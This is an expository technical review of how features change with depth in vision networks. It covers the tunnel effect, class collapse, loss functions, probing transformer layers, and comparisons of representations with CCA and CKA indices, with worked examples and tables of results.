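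The exchange failed on a harder pair of tasks, where the upper layers had learned something specific to their classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in two rounds of 50 classes. Swapping in the later tunnel cut accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6% with images 32 pixels wide, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with images 224 pixels wide.

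### What makes the tunnel longer or shorter

Harun and colleagues suspected that the tunnel effect was due in large part to small images and few classes. They also criticized the 2023 experiments for locating the tunnel only by accuracy on the training task. In one of their 17-layer VGGs, trained on 32-pixel images, the probe for the training task reached 95% of final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets had been falling since layer 9.

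They measured the drop itself. If a_m is the accuracy of the best layer on another dataset and a_p the accuracy of the penultimate layer (the one just below the classifier), the share retained is

r = 100 × a_p / a_m.

A network whose best layer reaches 60% and whose penultimate layer reaches 45% retains 75% of its best accuracy. Harun and colleagues classed networks that retained under 80% as having a strong tunnel, and those that retained 95% or more as having none. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, most of them on ImageNet-100, and probed every layer on eight other datasets. Averaged over those datasets, 39 networks had strong tunnels, 13 had medium, 8 had weak and 4 had none.

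They then compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect, or nearly so.

| Comparison | Share retained before | Share retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding augmentation (random crops and mirror images in training) | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| VGG at 32 pixels: no longer shrinking the image grid in the first two stages | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| VGG with 11 layers → VGG with 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
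| VGG with 11 layers → ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 62.8% |

The number of training classes mattered most of the eight properties examined. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, increasing the number of classes from 10 to 50 and then 100 greatly shrank the tunnel. With the number of classes fixed at 100, increasing the images per class from 100 to 700 had a fairly small effect. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least.

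The share of accuracy retained did not differ significantly between image resolutions of 32 and 64 pixels, and it improved only slightly at 128 and 224. Resolution had a large effect on another score, the product of above-chance accuracy on the training set and above-chance accuracy on the other dataset. Larger images mainly raised both accuracies, so the ratio between them changed little.

The comparison between the 11-layer VGG and ResNet-34 was meant to show the effect of having many weights per training image, but the networks also differ in depth and design. Harun and colleagues analyzed all eight properties together and attributed only a minor role to the number of weights, which the 2023 account had treated as the main cause.

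Most of the eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet had no tunnel, though two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with labels and one without, had weak ones. This fits a 2025 result from Babaiee and colleagues, in which a ResNet-50 with all its convolutional layers frozen lost 5 to 7 points on the opposite half of ImageNet. The two studies seem to disagree about depth, since Babaiee and colleagues found that deeper ResNets transferred better and Harun and colleagues that a deeper VGG transferred worse. A likely reason is that the extra VGG layers were added to a network already big enough for ImageNet-100, whereas the deeper ResNets had about 500 classes to learn and were also wider.

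Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the number of extractor layers grows with the diversity of the training data, and that with enough diversity the extractor takes up the whole network. On this account, the depth at which features become specific depends on both the network and its training set.

### Collapse towards the class means

Both groups connect the tunnel with neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Neural collapse occurs when training continues after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. In the penultimate layer, the activations for images of the same class converge towards the class mean, and the class means spread out until every pair is the same angle apart.

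That angle follows from a short calculation. Subtract the overall average from the K class means and scale them to length 1, giving m₁ to m_K. They add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c, so

0 = |m₁ + … + m_K|² = K + K(K − 1)c, and therefore c = −1/(K − 1).

Under collapse, the class means are 120 degrees apart for three classes and about 96 degrees apart for ten. The K means span only K − 1 dimensions, which is nine for CIFAR-10, so collapse would produce a numerical rank roughly equal to the number of classes.

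In the extreme case where every picture of a dog produces the same activations, no classifier can use them to tell a poodle from a terrier. A network trained on ImageNet, which has separate classes for many breeds, must produce different activations for them. This would explain why adding classes shortens the tunnel, while adding pictures of the same classes hardly does. Harun and colleagues also plotted the activations of an 11-layer VGG in two dimensions. The activations formed tight clusters from layer 8 upwards in the version trained at 32 pixels, but not in the version trained at 224 pixels.

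The match is not exact, however. Papyan and colleagues described something that happens at the end of training, but in the 2023 experiments the rank of VGG-19's deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 steps of gradient descent. ResNet-34's rank spiked at layer 29, which the 95% rule counts as part of its tunnel. The drop in rank that accompanies lower accuracy on other data could also be a side effect of whatever lowers the accuracy. A stronger test would change how tightly a network packs its classes while keeping its design and training images the same.

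### The training loss and the last few blocks

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, came close to such a test. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Nearly all classifiers use softmax cross-entropy, which for one image is

L = −z_c + log Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where z_c is the score of the correct class. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with this loss and with eight alternatives or additions that other researchers had proposed, using eight random seeds for each.

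Seven of the eight alternative losses did significantly better on ImageNet than the plain loss, with the best reaching 77.9% compared with 77.0%. But when Kornblith and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen penultimate layer for eight other datasets, the plain loss gave the best features on most of them. On a dataset of car models, it reached 60.3%, compared with 36.7% for cosine softmax, one of the two best losses on ImageNet, and 15.3% for squared error.

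They then looked for the layers responsible. According to CKA, a similarity index, networks trained with different losses had similar representations through most of their depth, and consistent differences appeared only from about block 13 of 16 onward. The share of active units also differed little between losses until the final stage of the network. In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of activations were non-zero with plain softmax, compared with under 25% with cosine softmax or squared error.

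Fine-tuning hid these effects, as it had in the 2014 experiments. Fine-tuning every layer on the new datasets gave an average accuracy between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses. The last blocks change a great deal during fine-tuning, so the original loss's effect on them mattered little afterwards.

What the better losses had in common was tighter classes. Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation as

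R² = 1 − d_within / d_total,

where d_within is the average distance between two images of the same class in the penultimate layer, d_total is the average distance between any two images, and distance is one minus the cosine. If those averages are 0.3 and 0.5, R² is 0.4. Plain softmax had the lowest value, 0.35, cosine softmax had 0.64 and squared error 0.85. Across the nine losses, higher separation went with worse transfer (a rank correlation of −0.93).

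The most convincing evidence comes from varying the temperature τ in the cosine softmax loss. In this loss, the score of a class is, apart from a constant for each class, the cosine between the image's activations and the class's weights, divided by τ. If the 999 other classes have equal scores, the correct class needs a score ln 999, or about 6.9, higher than theirs to get half the probability. That takes a lead of 0.07 in the cosine at τ = 0.01 and 0.55 at τ = 0.08, so a higher temperature forces the classes further apart.

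| Temperature τ | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Cars | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| 0.03 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 51.8 | 87.4 | 92.3 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 38.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 | 63.2 | 89.3 |

Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.08 leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged but lowers accuracy on cars by 13 points. These networks have the same design, training images and ImageNet accuracy, but their last layers differ greatly in how specific they are.

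Pets is an exception, but it fits the explanation. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so a network that packs each ImageNet class tightly has already learned to separate most of them. Kornblith and colleagues also trained a new ImageNet classifier on 40,000 images, and the networks with the most class separation did best. They describe such features as overfitted to the classes and not to the individual pictures. These results come from moderately sized convolutional networks trained with labels, and they expected that larger datasets with more classes might reduce the conflict between class separation and transfer.

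### Vision transformers

A vision transformer keeps a vector, called a token, for each image patch through all its layers. Many designs add a class token, from which the network predicts the label. Each block has an attention step, in which every token can take in information from every other, followed by a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Skip connections, the same as the residual connections in ResNets, run around both steps.

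Vision transformers divide work among their layers differently from convolutional networks. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared transformers with ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M, Google's very large collection of labelled images. Early layers resembled late layers much more in the transformers than in the ResNets. The lower half of a ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's, the upper half matched about the next third, and the transformer's top third did not match any of the ResNet's layers.

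Raghu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to attention, which gives even the first block access to the whole image, and partly to skip connections. When they removed the skip connections from one middle block, the layers before it no longer resembled those after it, and accuracy dropped by 4%.

When linear probes were trained on ten ImageNet images per class, those on the middle layers of large transformers pretrained on JFT-300M were about 30 percentage points more accurate than those on the same designs pretrained on ImageNet alone. The lower layers of a transformer pretrained on only 3% of JFT-300M closely resembled those of one pretrained on all of it, but the higher layers needed far more data to reach that similarity. As in AlexNet, the layers nearest the input depend least on the particular training set.

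In large models, the output layer is not always the best source of features. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a 50-layer transformer on 5.4 billion captioned images, and later on video, to give an image and its caption similar vectors. A linear classifier on its frozen features reached 89.5% on ImageNet classification, but for other tasks the best frozen features came from intermediate layers. Features from the right depth matched or exceeded those of a leading captioning model on language tasks and those of a leading self-supervised model on spatial tasks such as tracking.

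The best layer differed from task to task, which is hard to reconcile with a single layer where features stop being general. Captions seldom record exactly where an object's edge lies or how far away it is, so the last layers may lose such details because training did not require them. Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned the network further to move the useful features to its end. Most of their layer comparisons were probes only in a loose sense, because they trained an attention block on the frozen features for classification and larger decoders for detection and depth, and fine-tuned a language model for the language tasks. Tracking needed no trained decoder.

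### Layer by layer through DINO

The DINO models learn from images without labels or captions, so they have no list of classes for their features to collapse towards. *DINOv3* (2025) includes an analysis of every layer of the largest model in the series, which has about 7 billion weights. Accuracy in classification and in segmentation (labelling each region of the image) rose smoothly with depth. Results for estimating distance from the camera, tracking objects and matching points on 3D objects were best around layer 32, but only slightly better than at the last layer.

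*Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that in a smaller DINOv3 model with 24 layers, the last layers were best even for predicting distance. The study used linear regression to predict the distance of each image patch in 100 indoor photographs from the patch's activations, and the fit improved steadily with depth. However, it fitted a separate regression to each photograph, which measures how well a layer's activations can describe one scene. A layer could do well on this measure even if no single set of weights worked for all scenes.

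The best layer was different again for finding defects in manufactured goods from a single normal example. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025), layer 10 of a DINOv3 model worked best, layers 9 and 11 did about as well, and layers 6 and 12 did worse. This method also trains a small network on the features instead of a linear classifier.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* has the broadest comparison, covering 15 vision transformers, including the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, on 18 classification datasets. The researchers placed probes after every step inside each block as well as at the block's output. For the versions with 307 million weights, moving the probe from the final output to the best point in the network added 4.4 percentage points on average for a transformer trained with labels, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 1.7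 for DINOv3. DINOv3 gained nothing on flowers and 7.0 points on Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings. These gains are upper bounds because the researchers chose the best point using the test scores.

Harder datasets gained more, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between gain and difficulty. This is partly because a dataset on which the output already scores 99.7% has little room for improvement. In a cleaner test, the researchers trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption grew worse, the best depth moved to earlier layers.

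Much of the gain had little to do with depth, however. For 65% of the combinations of model and dataset, the best point was the activation inside the feedforward network, most often in the last block. Using that point in the last block, with no search, recovered 42% of the possible gain, while choosing the best block output for each dataset recovered 32%. So when performance drops at the last block's output, the block may still hold the information in a form that is easier to read before the output.

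### What a probe leaves out

Differences in width are one reason to be careful with such comparisons. A wider layer gives a linear classifier more features to use, and the activations inside a transformer's feedforward network are usually wider than the block's output. In convolutional networks, early layers are at a disadvantage because they have fewer channels. Raghu and colleagues allowed for this in 2021 by keeping several regions of the early ResNet layers separate instead of averaging over the whole image, and found that it made very little difference.

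The choice of tokens can change a curve more. In transformers trained with a class token, Raghu and colleagues found that probes on single patch tokens did poorly in the upper layers, probably because each token still represented mainly its own patch. In transformers that average all their tokens to predict the label, a probe on a single patch token from the top layer did about as well as one on the average. Probing only patch tokens would therefore wrongly suggest that networks with a class token lose class information near the top, when the class token holds it.

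A peak in the probe curve is also a weaker finding than a successful transfer, because the curve compares the layers of one network with each other and not with features learned on the new task. If layer 9 scores highest at 60% and a network trained on the new task scores 90%, layer 9's features are still much less suited to the task than features learned on it.

The main limitation of a linear probe is that it measures what a classifier can extract from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. A layer may hold the position of the main object in a form that a probe can decode easily, while the layers above ignore it. A layer can also matter to the network even if probe accuracy has stopped rising. Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of their VGG-19 to their weights from before training. These layers had barely changed during training, and probes below them were already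 about as accurate as the whole network, but resetting them significantly reduced the network's performance. The classifier at the top had adapted to the output of the trained tunnel layers, and the reset layers produced different output.

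## Ten CIFAR networks compared layer by layer: CCA against CKA

Copying a layer, fine-tuning it and probing it all test whether its features can be reused. Researchers use similarity indices to measure how closely separately trained networks agree. Many of these comparisons use small CIFAR-10 networks, which train in minutes, so a single study can include ten or even two hundred.

Two studies, in 2017 and 2018, found that networks differing only in random seed had similar representations in their lowest layers and at the output, but much less similar ones in between. In 2019, a third study used a different similarity index and could match almost every layer of one network to its counterpart in the others. The indices differ mainly in which changes to a layer's activations they ignore.

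### What an index should ignore

An index ignores a change if the change leaves the score the same. An index must at least ignore the order of the columns. A layer's 64 channels can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ orders, and the network's output is the same for every image as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order. The order a network ends up with depends on its random starting weights.

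A rotation, as in the earlier example of the cat and the car, mixes the columns but keeps the distance between any two images the same. Multiplying the whole table by a constant changes all the distances in proportion. An invertible linear change multiplies the table X by any matrix A that has an inverse. It can change the distances relative to one another, because it can stretch some directions a hundredfold and shrink others, as long as none shrinks to zero.

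Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, argued for ignoring all invertible linear changes. If the next layer multiplies X by its weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W makes no difference, because

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW.

The two networks compute the same function, so it seems reasonable to call their layers the same.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity index should ignore rotations and overall scale but no other linear change, whereas CCA ignores any invertible linear change. Two networks related by such a change can have the same output, but they would train differently, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which a layer's input varies most. They also found that the directions of largest variation were similar in networks with different starting weights, a similarity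 that an index misses if it ignores the size of the variation.

An index that ignores both rotations and the scale of each column must also ignore every invertible linear change, because any invertible matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a separate stretch of each column, and another rotation (possibly with a reflection).

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method that Harold Hotelling published in 1936. After subtracting the mean from every column, it looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible:

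ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v.

CCA then finds the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and continues until it has one pair for each of the p₁ columns of the narrower table. The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* gives the mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁)/p₁, and the mean of the squares as the standard ways to reduce these numbers to one score. Because w and v can take any values, they can undo any invertible linear change, so such changes don't affect the CCA score.

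A plain mean counts every direction equally, including faint ones that may be noise. Raghu and colleagues therefore apply CCA only to the principal components that account for 99% of each table's variance, and call the result singular vector CCA, or SVCCA. They had some evidence that the other directions can be dropped. In a CIFAR-10 network with a layer of 512 units, they kept only the 25 directions that SVCCA found most strongly shared with a second network. Without any retraining, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512.

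Using SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues found in 2017 that layers reached their final form in order from the input upward during training on CIFAR-10, except for the very top layers. A plain convolutional network and a ResNet were alike in their lower layers and progressively less so in higher ones. Two instances of the same convolutional network had similar first and last layers but dissimilar middle layers. The researchers also measured how strongly each layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet correlated with the network's final score for a class. The correlation rose at a lower layer for "firetruck" than for two pairs of similar-looking dog breeds, so information about different classes emerges at different depths.

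Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, studied the noise more closely. They compared a layer at various points in training with the same layer at the end. When the network had already reached its final accuracy, many of the correlations were still far from 1. Directions that had settled early stayed stable, while the others kept changing, and Morcos and colleagues took the changing ones to be noise that the network doesn't need. Their remedy is projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, which replaces the plain mean with

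PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th linear combination of the columns of X that CCA finds, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is column j of X. A direction hᵢ that is strong in many columns gets a large weight.

Five networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with one fixed set of random labels. To compare layers, each channel was averaged over all positions in the image. The early layers were equally similar in all the networks, whatever the labels, which agrees with the 2022 finding by Chowers and Weiss that first layers hardly depend on labels. In later layers, networks trained on true labels resembled each other more than networks trained on random labels did, but their distance from each other was still well above zero. At the output, the networks within each group agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images only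 those trained on true labels did.

Wider networks had more similar final layers. Morcos and colleagues varied the number of channels from a quarter to seven times the standard number, always comparing 128 channels of the final layer. As width increased, the PWCCA distance (one minus the score) fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. In untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training.

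### Linear CKA on four images

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. With centred columns, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of a column of Y with a column of X, so the numerator is large when the two tables have strong columns that vary together. The denominator makes the index 1 for identical tables, or for tables that differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

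Suppose two layers with two units each receive the same four images. In the first layer, X = [a, b], one unit has activations a = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separate images 1 and 2 from images 3 and 4. The other has activations b = (1, −1, 1, −1), which separate images 1 and 3 from images 2 and 4. The second layer, Y = [a, 0.1b], is the same except that its second unit's activations are ten times smaller.

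CCA gives 1, because a weight ten times larger on the second column of Y recovers b exactly. For CKA, the dot products are a·a = b·b = 4 and a·b = 0, so all three matrices are diagonal:

- XᵀX has 4 and 4 on the diagonal, and its norm is √32 ≈ 5.66.
- YᵀY has 4 and 0.04, and its norm is about 4.00.
- YᵀX has 4 and 0.4, and its squared norm is 16 + 0.16 = 16.16.

The result is 16.16 / (5.66 × 4.00) ≈ 0.71.

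In X, the images are at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, while in Y they form two tight pairs, with 0.2 between the images in a pair and 2 between the pairs. CKA is sensitive to this difference because ‖YᵀX‖² also equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which are tables of how similar each image is to every other. They are closely related to the tables of distances that neuroscientists use, called representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs).

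If b were missing from Y, CKA would be 0.707 instead of 0.714, so it barely distinguishes a weak b from a missing one.

The second comparison is between Y = [a, 0.1b] and Z = [a, 0.1c], where c = (1, −1, −1, 1) is uncorrelated with both a and b. The faint columns, 0.1b and 0.1c, are therefore uncorrelated with each other.

| Index | X = [a, b] and Y = [a, 0.1b] | Y = [a, 0.1b] and Z = [a, 0.1c] |
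|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.9999 |

CCA gives the faint column in each layer as much weight as column a, while CKA almost ignores it. SVCCA gives 1 for Y and Z only because column a accounts for 99.01% of the variance in each, just enough for the 99% rule to drop the faint column. With 0.11 in place of 0.1, column a would account for 98.8%, SVCCA would keep both columns, and the score would fall to 0.5.

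### Which answer to want

The better index depends on what the comparison is for. If we want to know whether a linear probe, or a new layer trained on top, could extract the same information from both layers, then X and Y are equivalent and 1 is the right answer. For example, if a separates animals from vehicles and b separates indoor from outdoor scenes, a probe can read both from either layer. If we want to know whether two networks place the same images near each other, 0.71 is a better answer, because images 1 and 2 are far apart in X and close together in Y.

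The faint directions of a real layer are also often partly noise, which favours CKA for most comparisons of whole layers. But Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that the size of a principal component did not correspond directly to the amount of information it carried. CKA may therefore miss a real difference in a faint but important direction.

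Kornblith and colleagues showed that canonical ridge, a variant of CCA that penalises large weights, connects CCA to linear CKA. With suitable normalisation and layers of equal width, its score equals mean squared CCA when the penalty κ is 0 and approaches linear CKA as κ grows without limit. For X and Y above, the score falls from 1 at κ = 0 to 0.95 at κ = 0.04, 0.74 at κ = 1, and 0.71 in the limit. It falls because reading b from Y requires a weight of 10, and the penalty on that weight grows with κ.

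*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear decoders of two layers agree, but penalize the decoders' weights differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that the changes to a representation that a similarity index ignores determine which family of predictors it uses to compare layers.

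### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for choosing between the indices. If two networks of the same design are trained from different random starting weights, the most similar layer in the second network to each layer of the first should be the one in the same position. They ran the check on ten instances of Tiny-10, a small convolutional network that averaged 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each instance has nine layers, excluding the output layer, so comparing every ordered pair of networks takes 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 searches. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

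They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has twelve sublayers. The table gives a range because they recorded activations at four points within each sublayer.

| Index | Ignores invertible linear changes? | Correct layer, Tiny-10 (%) | Correct layer, Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | yes | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean of squares | yes | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
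| SVCCA, mean | if the 99% rule keeps the same directions | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | if the 99% rule keeps the same directions | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | no | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | in one of the two tables | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | no | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| CKA with RBF kernel | no | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

Linear regression predicts the columns of one table from those of the other, and its score is the share of variance explained. The RBF kernel replaces dot products with a function of the distance between two images, and the row gives results for one kernel width. A narrower kernel lowered success on Tiny-10 to 80.6%.

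On Tiny-10, linear CKA made about six mistakes in 810 searches, while every version of CCA performed close to chance or worse. PWCCA's 11.1% is the accuracy from choosing the same layer every time. Kornblith and colleagues tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none recovered the order of the layers.

On the Transformers, by contrast, CCA did about as well as linear CKA, and at some points better. Its main weakness probably didn't show there because the tables had 75,804 rows, one for each word or word fragment in the test sentences, and all the layers were equally wide.

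The test assumes that networks with different starting weights learn corresponding layers, which is part of what researchers wanted to find out. It is still good evidence that they do, because an index could not pick the right layer 99.3% of the time if there were no correspondence. The middle layers that seemed unrelated in 2017 did have something in common that SVCCA did not detect. But the test concerns only the ranking of layers. An index passes if a layer's counterpart scores 0.60 and all the others 0.55, so success doesn't mean that the matched layers are nearly the same, or that deep layers agree as closely as early ones.

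Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) later used the test as a benchmark for language models in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. For each model, their method picks a set of example words whose activations can be combined to approximate all the others. It then scores two models by how much their sets overlap. They report that this method outperformed CKA and SVCCA.

### When a layer has more units than there are images

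CCA's failure on convolutional networks is partly mathematical. To compare two different layers, researchers usually have to give each channel at each position its own column, because the positions in one layer don't correspond to those in the other. The first layer of Tiny-10 has 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, which gives 16,384 columns, more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that in such a case an index that ignores invertible linear changes cannot distinguish layers at all. Take two tables X and Y, each with n rows (the images) and p ≥ n columns, and suppose that in neither table is any row a weighted sum of the others. Add p − n rows to X to make a square, invertible matrix X′, and do the same with Y to get Y′. Now let

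A = X′⁻¹Y′, so that X′A = Y′.

The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, and A is invertible. Since the index ignores multiplication by A, it gives X and Y the same similarity to any third table Z:

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

This holds even if X comes from a trained network and Y is full of random numbers. The same happens in the four-image example, where centred columns can vary in only three independent directions, a, b and c. Any layer with three independent units covers all three, so CCA gives 1 for any two such layers, whatever they compute.

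The theorem does not strictly apply to the matching test, because Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 training images to give CCA a better chance. But the problem arises gradually. If two tables are unrelated, their mean squared CCA is on average about p₂/n, where p₂ is the number of columns in the wider one. With 50,000 images, that is 0.33 for a table of 16,384 columns and 0.05 for one of 2,304. A narrow layer's score is therefore inflated more when it is compared with the widest layers, which may be why CCA so often picked the wrong layer.

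Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, reran the test on Tiny-10 networks with only 1,024 images and eight layers. CCA found the right layer 12.5% of the time, the chance rate for eight layers, with no variation between runs. This would be expected if every layer's table had more columns (units) than rows (images), and even the smallest of Tiny-10's eight convolutional layers has 2,304 units. Linear CKA scored 94.4%. Orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that brings one table closest to the other, scored 66.0%, so a measure that ignores rotations but not other linear changes does not necessarily do well on the test. The paper's own index, which compares how strongly layers respond to small changes in the image, scored up to 93.8%.

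### What CKA shows about depth

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to compare ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, on test images from both datasets. By this measure, the networks' early layers were similar and their later layers were not. The early-layer similarity came from training, since it was much lower between trained and untrained networks.

This is evidence for a change from general to specific features that doesn't depend on transferring layers. It also agrees with the 2014 transfer test on the two halves of ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain photographs 32 pixels wide, so the result shows that early layers are similar only when the classes differ and the kind of image stays the same. A low score for the later layers also doesn't prove that they couldn't be reused, since the score only measures how similar they are.

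Two networks trained on the same dataset share rather little in their later layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the 64-unit layer before the classifier, two CIFAR-10 networks agreed in only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes. The shared directions were mainly those with the largest variance. One explanation is that the labels force this agreement, as they do in the output layer, and that the remaining directions are left mostly to chance. If so, networks trained on CIFAR-100 should differ from CIFAR-10 networks in their last layers, because their labels require a different set of directions.

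The similarity probably goes beyond the class labels, though. CKA calculated separately for the images of each CIFAR-10 class, then averaged, gave scores similar to those for all images together. So two networks also represent the differences between one dog and another in somewhat similar ways. The ten directions might still account for this if, for example, a dog that looks a little like a cat has activations shifted towards the cat class in both networks.

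CKA can also compare the layers of a single network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a ten-layer network two, four and eight times. Average accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8% when they doubled the layers, then fell to 93.7% at four times the depth and 91.3% at eight. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to that of the last layer, and the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Masarczyk and colleagues introduced the term "tunnel" for such a stretch of layers in 2023. ResNets did not have this problem.

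As the number of channels increased, networks with different starting weights became more alike and CKA approached 1, similar to what Morcos and colleagues had reported. Early layers reached this level with fewer channels than later layers did, so some of the disagreement between deep layers in small networks may come from a shortage of channels rather than from depth itself. CKA can also overstate similarity when a layer has many units and there are few images, which may explain part of the rise. Networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network in the experiment, so width affects which representation a network learns as well as how reliably it learns it.

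## Ten networks that differ only in random seed

Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 matching test showed which layers of two networks correspond, but not how alike those layers are. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues measured this in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020). They trained ten instances of each network design, changing only the random starting weights. Even the order of the training images stayed the same.

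Mehrer and colleagues were motivated by neuroscience, where researchers often compare one trained network with recordings from the visual cortex and draw conclusions about the brain from the fit. If another seed would have given noticeably different deep layers, some of those conclusions may be due to chance. They therefore compared the networks with one another, using the method that neuroscientists use to compare networks with brains.

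### Tables of distances

The method starts from a layer's representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with one row and one column per image. Each entry is the distance between the layer's activations for two images. The table's size depends only on the number of images, so the RDMs of two networks can be compared entry by entry without matching their units, even if the layers have different widths.

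Mehrer and colleagues define representational consistency as the squared correlation between the corresponding entries of two RDMs, counting each pair of images once. It is 1 if the distances in one network are an exact linear function of the distances in the other, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the test images are a tabby cat, a white cat, a red car and a white car. In network 1, the activations are (0, 2) for the tabby, (0, 0) for the white cat, (3, 2) for the red car and (3, 0) for the white car. Network 2 is the same except that the two cars' activations are swapped. The ordinary (Euclidean) distances between the images' activations are as follows.

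| Pair of images | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby and white cat | 2 | 2 |
| Red car and white car | 2 | 2 |
| Tabby and red car | 3 | 3.6 |
| White cat and white car | 3 | 3.6 |
| Tabby and white car | 3.6 | 3 |
| White cat and red car | 3.6 | 3 |

The average cat is at (0, 1) and the average car at (3, 1) in both networks, so the category centres agree perfectly. The six distances correlate at 0.72, giving a consistency of 0.52. All of the agreement in the distances comes from the gap between the categories, since both networks place images of the same category closer together than images of different categories. The two networks are exact opposites in which cat is nearer to which car.

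Squaring makes the numbers look lower than the correlations many other studies report. A consistency of 44%, for example, corresponds to a correlation of 0.67.

### The decline with depth

The main experiment used two convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10. All-CNN-C has nine layers, and its ten instances scored between 84.4% and 85.9%. All-CNN-7 has seven layers and scored between 77.6% and 79.0%. Ten instances give 45 pairs to compare. For each layer, Mehrer and colleagues computed RDMs from 1,000 test images, 100 per class, so each RDM contains 499,500 distances, one for each pair of images.

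In both designs, the first layers were highly consistent across networks, and agreement fell with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in All-CNN-7. Width may explain this gap, since the last layer has 10 channels in All-CNN-C and 1,024 in All-CNN-7, and wider layers also agreed better in earlier studies by Morcos and colleagues and by Kornblith and colleagues. But All-CNN-7 was also less accurate, and Mehrer and colleagues trained it with a different version of gradient descent, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

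A repeat of the experiment used ten instances of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with larger photographs of the same ten classes as test images. Consistency again fell from the early layers to the late ones, but not steadily. It was lowest, at 62%, in fc6, the first fully connected layer, and was back at 84% in the penultimate layer, just below the classifier. In the 2014 transfer test on AlexNet, by contrast, the loss from specificity grew up to layer 7. A layer that is tied to its task can therefore be more reproducible across seeds than the layer beneath it, perhaps because all the networks are trained on the same labels.

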